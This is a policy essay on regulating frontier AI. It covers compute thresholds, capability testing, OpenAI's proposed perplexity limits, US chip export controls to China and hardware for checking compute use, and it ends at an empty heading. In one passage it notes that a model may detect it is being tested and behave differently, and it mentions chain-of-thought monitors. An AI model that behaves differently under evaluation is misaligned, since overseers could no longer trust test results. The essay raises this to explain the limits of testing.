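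The extra inference can take very little compute for someone with only a few questions. A model with 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. Answering one question with 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each takes 8 × 10^17 operations, or a few GPU-hours. The user could ask 125 million such questions before reaching 10^26 operations. A company with hundreds of millions of customers may therefore prefer to train a better model once, while a criminal who needs one working cyberattack would do better to run more attempts.

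Small models can also acquire abilities from large ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in December 2024 that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and never released it. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Anthropic instead used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score that model's answers. Sonnet was much cheaper to run. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet and $75 for an earlier Opus model.

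Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses it to train a small one with only 5 × 10^25, and releases only the small one. In California, the large model makes the company a frontier developer, but the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it because it is never released. The small model is below the threshold unless the state also counts the compute used for the large one. A large developer would still have to assess the risks of using the large model internally.

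The gap is wider when the teacher model belongs to another company. A developer that pays for millions of answers from a rival's model and trains on them gets some of the benefit of the rival's compute. The EU sensibly counts the operations used to generate the data, but those are a tiny fraction of the operations used to train the rival's model.

### Is a rough filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, called compute thresholds shortsighted in 2024. According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that more training compute does not consistently mean more risk, that the relationship between the two changes as algorithms improve, and that some of what a model can do depends on how people use it after training. The small biology model described earlier supports her argument, since it could be dangerous despite taking very little compute.

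Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing in the same year, accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but defend a threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. They argue that evaluations and risk assessments should then determine what the developer has to do.

Hooker is right that nobody should judge how dangerous a model is from its compute, and Heim and Koessler don't propose to. They disagree about whether a compute threshold, used as a first filter, misses too many dangerous models. Missing a dangerous model is worse than selecting a harmless one, because nobody may examine the dangerous model until it has done damage, while the developer of the harmless one loses some time and money on an evaluation. That is a good reason to set the threshold low, as the EU did, and to keep the duties it automatically triggers light.

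Later work has mostly moved towards combining thresholds with other tools. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. It also cites work by Pistillo and colleagues that supports thresholds as a practical tool, as long as regulators also evaluate capabilities and monitor models after release. Watson goes further, proposing to replace the single number with a weighted score for several sources of capability.

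Somebody would have to choose the weights for a weighted score, and developers would dispute the choices, although such a score sounds fairer. It could also lose the main practical advantage of a threshold, that a company can work out for itself whether a law applies. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds are necessary but insufficient. "Useful" might be more accurate than "necessary", since a government could also start from a list of companies.

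### Regulating companies instead of models

Anyone would count OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as frontier developers, whichever of their models used the most compute. A law could give such companies duties that cover everything they do, including experiments and models they use only internally. Denain and Wu found that most research and development compute goes to work other than final training runs. A rule about a single model can miss nearly all of that work. A company also has one security team and one set of managers, so it makes sense to regulate these once instead of separately for each model.

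New York's original law covered only models that took both more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). At Denain and Wu's rental prices and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations on H100s cost $105 million to $211 million, so the two tests would have covered nearly the same models. But as computing became cheaper, the $100 million test would have exempted a growing number of models above 10^26 operations.

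Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. California had added that test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California State Assembly. A committee first proposed a threshold of $100 million, and the legislature settled on $500 million.

Both states still use a compute threshold to decide who is a frontier developer, so their laws combine the two approaches. A company that makes billions from a powerful model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under either law if it has never trained a model with more compute.

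Revenue is also a strange measure of danger. A lab with no revenue could raise $5 billion from investors, spend most of it on GPUs and train the most capable model in the world without facing the heavier duties. A start-up whose revenue grew from $400 million to $4 billion in one year would not face them until the following January. A retailer with a small AI team would face them as soon as the team started a large enough training run.

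Annual spending on research compute would be a better test. It would cover a lab without a product, and it would have covered OpenAI in 2025 regardless of how many operations it took to train GPT-5. However, companies would have to disclose a figure that most keep private, and they could argue about what counts as research. A legislature may reasonably prefer revenue because accountants already check it.

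Any test based on company size misses small companies with dangerous models. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. With efficiency tripling each year, such models could appear within a few years.

### Testing what a model can do

The most direct approach is to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power station. If it can, the developer has to take precautions, however little compute was used to train it. This would work better than any measure of size for GPT-5, the small biology model and a small model trained on a large one's outputs.

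Existing laws use capability to some extent. It is the underlying legal test in the EU, and California requires large developers to define their own capability thresholds and explain how they assess them. OpenAI applied its own capability threshold when it restricted Astra in August because of the model's hacking ability. But companies that write their own thresholds may set them at different levels, and each can change its thresholds later as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

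Government testers could apply the same standard to all developers. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers. Ansari notes that this avoids relying on an outdated compute threshold, but it works only while developers choose to take part.

Developers also can't run capability tests until they have at least a partly trained model, and by then someone could steal the model or use it inside the company. The tests are expensive because specialists have to write the tasks and keep replacing them as models improve. Poor performance doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

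No government could run such tests on every model, so testers need a way to choose which ones to test. Training compute is still a fairly good way to choose most of them, but small specialised models, such as those trained on biological data, would need to be selected another way. The test result, rather than the operation count, would then decide whether the developer faces strict duties.

### Limits based on perplexity

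Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argues that the best guide to a model's general intelligence is how well it predicts text after pre-training. He wants AI companies to agree on a limit based partly on this measure, and to stay within it until they can better understand and monitor their models.

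A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To test it, researchers take text that wasn't in its training data and look at the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower is better. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to three correct tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.92 and its perplexity is about 2.5. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

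Pachocki's figures are log-perplexities measured on OpenAI's internal code. The next table converts them, assuming natural logarithms, and adds a model that Microsoft measured on the same code.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
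| OpenAI model that began to solve open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These seemingly small steps add up over a long text. The model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 does. To predict the next line of a program that well, a model probably has to infer much of the program's purpose. Pachocki links scores below 0.8 to major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

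A limit on perplexity would solve much of the problem with efficiency gains. If a developer finds an algorithm that trains an equally good model with a third of the compute, the perplexity stays the same, so the limit would still apply. Tenobrus, who works at METR and was commenting in a personal capacity, called it a much better direction than compute alone for this reason, according to thezvi.

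A developer can also track perplexity during training and estimate its final value from smaller runs. The developer could therefore stop training before reaching an agreed limit, which isn't possible with a test run only on the finished model.

Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties. Labs use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task that people care about. It leaves out improvements made after pre-training, such as training a model to reason. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach that floor, the score will improve more slowly, and each small gain could bring a larger jump in ability.

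The most serious gap in the measure is probably that it misses progress made after pre-training. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, over almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved enormously, mostly because of reasoning. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of that progress. GPT-5 is therefore a hard case for Pachocki's measure as well as for compute thresholds, which is presumably why he proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

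Comparing labs' models is difficult partly because labs split text into tokens differently. Suppose a passage of 1,000 bytes becomes 250 tokens in one lab's system and 225 in another's. If the first lab's model scores 0.9 per token and the second's scores 1.0, both total 225 and predict the passage equally well, but the first seems better because its score per token is lower. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models only because it splits text the same way and had access to OpenAI's test data.

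Other objections concern what the score means. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a limit, because a company can't tell in advance whether 0.72 is safe and 0.70 isn't.

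Pachocki didn't propose a first limit. His example of what companies should develop before passing a limit was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Reuters reported that he hadn't specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). For now, the proposal is useful as disclosure and as a starting point for negotiation.

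A binding limit would also give developers a reason to manipulate the score. A company could leave most code out of pre-training and teach the model to program afterwards. The pre-trained model would do badly on a test made of code and so stay within the limit, even though the final model could be as capable as one that broke it. A secret test covering many kinds of text would make this harder, but an independent party would have to hold it, since Google and Anthropic are unlikely to accept a limit measured on OpenAI's private code.

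## Export controls on AI chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries. It gives each chip a performance score and requires a licence for chips that score too high. The limits also cover many chips made abroad with American equipment. The US government has tightened and loosened the limits several times since 2022, and the Chinese government has held back imports of chips that the US had agreed to sell. China almost certainly has less computing power than it would otherwise have had, but the effect on its AI models is much harder to establish.

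### How a chip gets its score

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, uses a score called total processing performance (TPP). CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains how to calculate it. The exporter multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation, repeats this for every precision the chip supports, and takes the highest result:

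TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 4% above |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times as high |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about half |

The score multiplies operations per second by the number of bits per operation, so a company cannot lower it by quoting a different precision. The H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, but each counts for half as much, so the score stays the same.

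Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a full licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Officials also worried that buyers could combine large numbers of slightly weaker chips. Lowering the threshold to 1,600 would have covered gaming chips and discontinued hardware, so officials added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 needs a full licence if its density is at least 5.92. Less dense chips can fall into a middle category with a faster procedure.

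Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and it narrowly misses even the middle category. That category starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, and its density is 2.9 if its logic circuits cover 814 square millimetres, as the H100's do.

A chip below the export threshold can still be good at inference, because the speed of generating text often depends more on how fast a chip reads memory than on how fast it calculates. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it to generate one token for a single user. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second and the H100 about 3.35, so the H20 could generate at most 57 tokens a second and the H100 at most 48. The H100 is far better at training and at serving many users at once, because it calculates 6.7 times as fast and those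 tasks allow many calculations with each parameter read.

This matters more now than in 2023. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, so a chip that is good at inference can also help build new models.

### Four years of changing limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, and certain goods for supercomputers. The government also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. It imposed these controls to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance. The 2022 rule restricted only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly.

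In October 2023 the Bureau issued a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the link-speed test with the density measure. Removing the link-speed test was enough to cover the A800 and H800, because they do 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 and so already scored above 4,800. Officials said the density measure would cover them, according to Export Compliance Daily. The rule also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China.

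In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a worldwide licensing rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. That May, the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule. The administration didn't formally withdraw the rule until November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

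In April 2025 the government also began requiring a licence for the H20, despite its low score. The requirement worked as a ban, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government reversed the decision around mid-2025.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump went much further by announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, with larger and faster memory. It scores about 15,800, while the chip the government had blocked eight months earlier scores 2,368.

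US officials had come to think that strict limits were encouraging Chinese companies to develop their own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The officials hoped that selling China an older chip would slow that development while American companies kept the newest ones for themselves.

### What China may buy and what it has received

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's decision into effect on 15 January. Officials now consider licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, do not qualify. The GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, which would give it a TPP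 of nearly 40,000. Officials presume that they will refuse a licence for such a chip.

The seller of an eligible chip has to meet several conditions:

- Its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the US for use there.
- The sales can't delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.
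- An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment.

The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them into the US before sending them to China, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff.

In February 2026 Nvidia had a licence for a small number of H200s but no revenue from them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* attributes the lack of deliveries to guidance from the Chinese government, which reportedly also feared that chips passing through the US might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

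Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the figure covers the whole Hopper family, so the H200's share is unknown. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, said China had largely refused deliveries even before that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

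About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia's reported sales of $2.4 billion for the quarter are the only figure here that comes from the company itself. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that would pay for 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong are not included in those sales, or the press figure is too high.

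### The bills before Congress

In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last key lawmaker approved the addition on 3 December. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The administration already refuses to allow those sales, so the ban would change little at first, but it would stop a president from allowing them later, as Trump did with the H200. The version first introduced in the House would also give Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense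 Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This power is limited because a president can veto a joint resolution, and the licence would come from his own administration.

The Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act is meant to reduce smuggling, partly by requiring ways to check where chips are.

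The bills gained support in November after a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed also faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The scandal explains the timing of the push in Congress but is not evidence about whether the controls work.

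### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI has two estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute, just over 5% and about 10%, which measure slightly different things. Together they suggest that China had the equivalent of one to two million H100s at the end of 2025.

If the H200s in Hong Kong total 600,000, they would increase China's computing power by 30 to 60%.

Smuggling would raise China's total by an unknown amount. Every 100,000 smuggled H100s would add 5 to 10% to China's stock, so the true figure could be well above Epoch AI's lower estimate but still far below the American total. In response to the problem, the US government has imposed new licence requirements on five countries where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

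Rented chips may be a bigger omission, because Chinese companies can use American chips in data centres outside China, and ownership figures don't count those as Chinese. When the US restricted this practice in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA. That is about as much as the $50 billion that Huang has said the whole Chinese market for AI chips could reach in the coming years. Some of the lost revenue may come from customers who aren't Chinese, but the forecast still suggests that Chinese companies have been using far more American computing power than they own.

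Chinese chipmakers are also producing more. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's opinion piece against the three bills. The piece gives no source for the number.

Even if the number is right, it is small compared with world sales. The world's chipmakers would have sold about 11.6 million H100-equivalents in those six months if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Huawei's chips would make up about 5% of that if each matched an H100, or 2.5% if each were half as powerful. In the second case, the H200s in Hong Kong would equal about a year of Huawei's output.

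### How far behind the models are

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla report, which estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were just over four months behind the leading closed American models. Many of the open models are Chinese, but the estimate isn't specifically about China. It also excludes unreleased models, and American labs may hold back their best ones for longer.

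A four-month lag is surprisingly short by rough arithmetic. On Epoch AI's figures, the US has acquired about seven times as much new AI compute as China since 2022. The compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute at the frontier grows about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the compute and equally good algorithms should be eight or nine months behind.

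Chinese developers may have done better than their chip supply would suggest because they put a larger share of their chips into a few models, or because they rent chips abroad. They can also learn from published research and train on the answers of American models. If the tests measure the skills that are easiest to copy, they may overstate how good the Chinese models are. A small gap in model performance suggests that a large lead in chips gives only a modest lead in models, but it doesn't prove that the controls have failed.

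### What the controls caused

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. China used to account for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025, they would have had about four million H100-equivalents, two to four times as many as Epoch AI's estimates imply they had.

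But that comparison overstates the effect of the controls. American companies greatly increased their AI spending after 2022, so China's share would probably have fallen even under free trade. Since 2025, Beijing's own restrictions have also kept chips out of China.

Huawei's growth is just as hard to attribute to the controls. They must have helped it, since Chinese buyers who couldn't get an H100 had to buy something else. But China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022, and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. Huawei's shipments less than doubled in a year, slower than the growth in world sales of computing power, although its newer chips may be more powerful.

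The US decision to relax its rules on the H200 was the closest thing to a test of whether export controls alone were driving Chinese companies to Huawei. If they were, the companies should have switched back to Nvidia. Some wanted to, but Beijing restricted their purchases to reduce dependence on American technology. The controls may have done lasting damage because China learned from them not to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Or Beijing might have pursued independence anyway, in which case selling it more chips only helps it in the meantime. The episode fits both explanations, but it is clearer evidence against the hope that selling older chips would keep China dependent, because that plan needed Beijing's cooperation.

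### Is the lead worth the lost sales?

Supporters of the controls think a longer American lead would be useful. Fist and colleagues argue that it would give the US more time to manage the risks of AI and more leverage in international negotiations. A four-month lead wouldn't leave much room for the longer delays that some people want for safety work. Anthropic's six-week postponement would use up about a third of it.

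The two benefits partly conflict, because the US has to keep withholding its best chips to maintain its lead but has to be willing to sell them if it wants to use them as a bargaining tool. Trump announced the H200 decision after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, but the concession isn't worth much in a negotiation if Beijing declines to use it.

Nvidia argues that the controls reduce its sales and strengthen its Chinese rivals. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that Chinese chipmakers could disrupt the structure of the global AI industry in the long term. A former congressman writing in Townhall makes a similar case from experience. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then advertised satellites without American parts so that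 buyers could avoid the rules, and the American industry suffered.

The comparison is a fair warning, but AI chips are harder to replace than satellite parts were, because few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. The argument about lost sales is also weak while chips are scarce. Kress herself said the November rules would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If the shortage ends, each blocked sale to China will cost Nvidia much more.

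The dispute depends heavily on chipmaking equipment. Refusing to sell China chips gives Huawei a protected market, and the money it earns there can pay for developing better chips. If Huawei can't get the machines to make them, the extra demand helps it much less. This is the case for the Match Act, which matters to ASML because the Dutch company expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. When the Senate moved in July to include the three bills, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It threatened unspecified countermeasures after the November rule.

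### Countries in between

The controls also affect countries they do not target. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips for American companies are exempt if the required monthly reports reach the US government. An American cloud provider can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for the US government to decide on one.

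US officials give the risk of diversion as their reason, and the Megaspeed allegations show that the concern has some basis. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage in those markets, and Malaysian companies have no vote on the policy. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Commerce officials can impose import restrictions and other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion.

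The unpredictability of US rules may bother these countries as much as the limits. Data centres take years to plan and build, but the worldwide rule of January 2025 lasted four months before the next administration abandoned it, and the five-country rule took effect three days after the US government released it. A government that can't tell what the US will allow next year has a reason to consider Chinese chips, even if they are worse. For now, it would have trouble buying many because Huawei sells almost entirely within China.

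### Who benefits from the controls

OpenAI reportedly supports the three bills, and some critics question its motives. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety. He added that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable because cheaper models are catching up with theirs, and he warned against letting these companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, also thinks the labs have both safety and commercial concerns.

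American labs have another interest in the controls because they are short of chips themselves. Any factory capacity that Nvidia doesn't use for Chinese orders can supply its other customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's largest users of AI chips. A 2025 proposal, the Gain AI Act, would have given American companies first choice of advanced chips. Nvidia led the lobbying that removed it from that year's defence bill, and the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million on the effort.

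Nearly every company in this debate would gain or lose billions of dollars from the outcome, so their motives don't help much to decide who is right. Those motives are a good reason to discount claims that outsiders can't check, such as a lab's warning about a rival's model or Nvidia's forecast of what Huawei will do. The controls also only partly serve the labs' interest in limiting competition, because they can delay the next Chinese model but don't remove the open ones that people have already downloaded.

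## Checking how compute is used

Governments can enforce a rule about compute only if someone can check who used how much of it, and for what. Voluntary promises also need checking, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it was keeping its 20% compute pledge for safety work. An inspector could find out how a developer used its compute by reading its code and data, but this would expose the developer's secrets, so most proposed methods try to give the inspector useful information without that access.

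In a 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms as usable today, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings are one person's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may privately be further along. Still, it is fairly clear that a government supervising companies on its own territory can use existing methods, while rival countries checking on each other would need several that don't exist yet. A determined and well-funded organisation could probably evade any single check, so most proposals combine several.

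### Company reports and customer records

A regulator can start by asking the developer how many chips it used and for how long. This costs very little, but the answer is only as reliable as the company unless an auditor compares it with invoices and internal records. Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the highest level, which they don't think is feasible yet, auditors would make short-notice visits, take sample chips apart and look for active deception.

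Cloud providers already record a customer's chip-hours, how the chips are connected, and how much power they draw. Ansari rates these records as usable today. The records don't cover chips that a developer owns, and no provider can see what its customer rents elsewhere.

Providers could also verify who their largest customers are, who owns them and what they want the chips for. Egan and Heim propose that a provider count each customer's chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a customer would reach it in about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so a provider might start asking questions at 35 million. At 20% utilisation, it would take 140 million. A provider that doesn't know the utilisation would have to assume the higher rate, and would question some customers who are well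 below the threshold.

The US duty to identify foreign cloud customers ended along with the 2023 executive order, but a Commerce Department rule has partly restored it since 19 November 2026. According to Kasanmascheff, certain chip shipments now need a licence if they go to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. An operator may also need a licence to start using chips it already has for such a customer. It can hardly comply without finding out where its large customers are based, but it doesn't have to learn what they are training.

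### Telling training from other work

A provider can often guess what kind of job a customer is running by looking at power use, network traffic and how busy the chips' arithmetic units and memory are. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, in tests on data from an MIT computing cluster. Ansari considers the method usable today with cooperative customers, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who want to hide what they are running.

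A classifier that is 95% accurate still produces many false alarms when training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 10,000 large jobs, 200 of them training runs, and the classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 190 of the training runs and 490 of the other jobs, so 72% of its alarms are false. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to an email to the customer, but not if the provider shuts the job down.

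Power use alone is a weaker signal. Training BLOOM, an open language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, and a climate simulation can draw power just as steadily. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

### Where a chip is

Export controls depend on where chips end up, and a chip can help prove its location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most popular method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a cryptographic signature that confirms its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

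If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 4 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 1,500 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, since a congested network also causes delays.

Researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100s. Brass and Aarne, cited by Ansari, estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru.

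Eastland reports that an industry group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the US to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify before a Senate committee three days later.

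According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool is an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. On Blackwell and newer chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect some sites in person after delivery, and that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Depending on the chip model, 100,000 GPUs would be 0.5% to 1.3% of the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the requirement or disclosed any penalties.

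The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the annual defence package, would write such checks into law. According to Eastland, it would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Accounts of an earlier version differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a release from the bill's supporters, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March didn't force companies to adopt tracking, accepted some existing security practices and allowed waivers. If the final law is equally flexible, an exporter might comply by having someone count its chips periodically. A careful count would detect missing chips, but only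 after they were gone.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is renting the chip, so a government that wants to control rentals also has to make operators identify their customers.

### Chips that record or limit their own use

A chip that counted its own operations would give a regulator a count of the operations run in any data centre, including one the developer owns. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips. Reusing them would be the cheapest option, but Ansari thinks it would also be the weakest, because engineers designed them to help with debugging rather than to resist tampering.

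Two more ambitious designs would need new hardware. Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip. Each block would count down an allowance and disable part of the chip when the allowance ran out, unless a new authorisation arrived. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. A related design, FlexHEG, would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in or out. According to Ansari, nobody has manufactured either design.

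Some high-end chips already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about which program ran, without revealing the program. A lab could use one to prove that it had run a particular safety test. In the versions Ansari reviewed, this worked on only one GPU at a time, so it couldn't cover a frontier training run. Nvidia planned to extend it.

### Inspecting data centres

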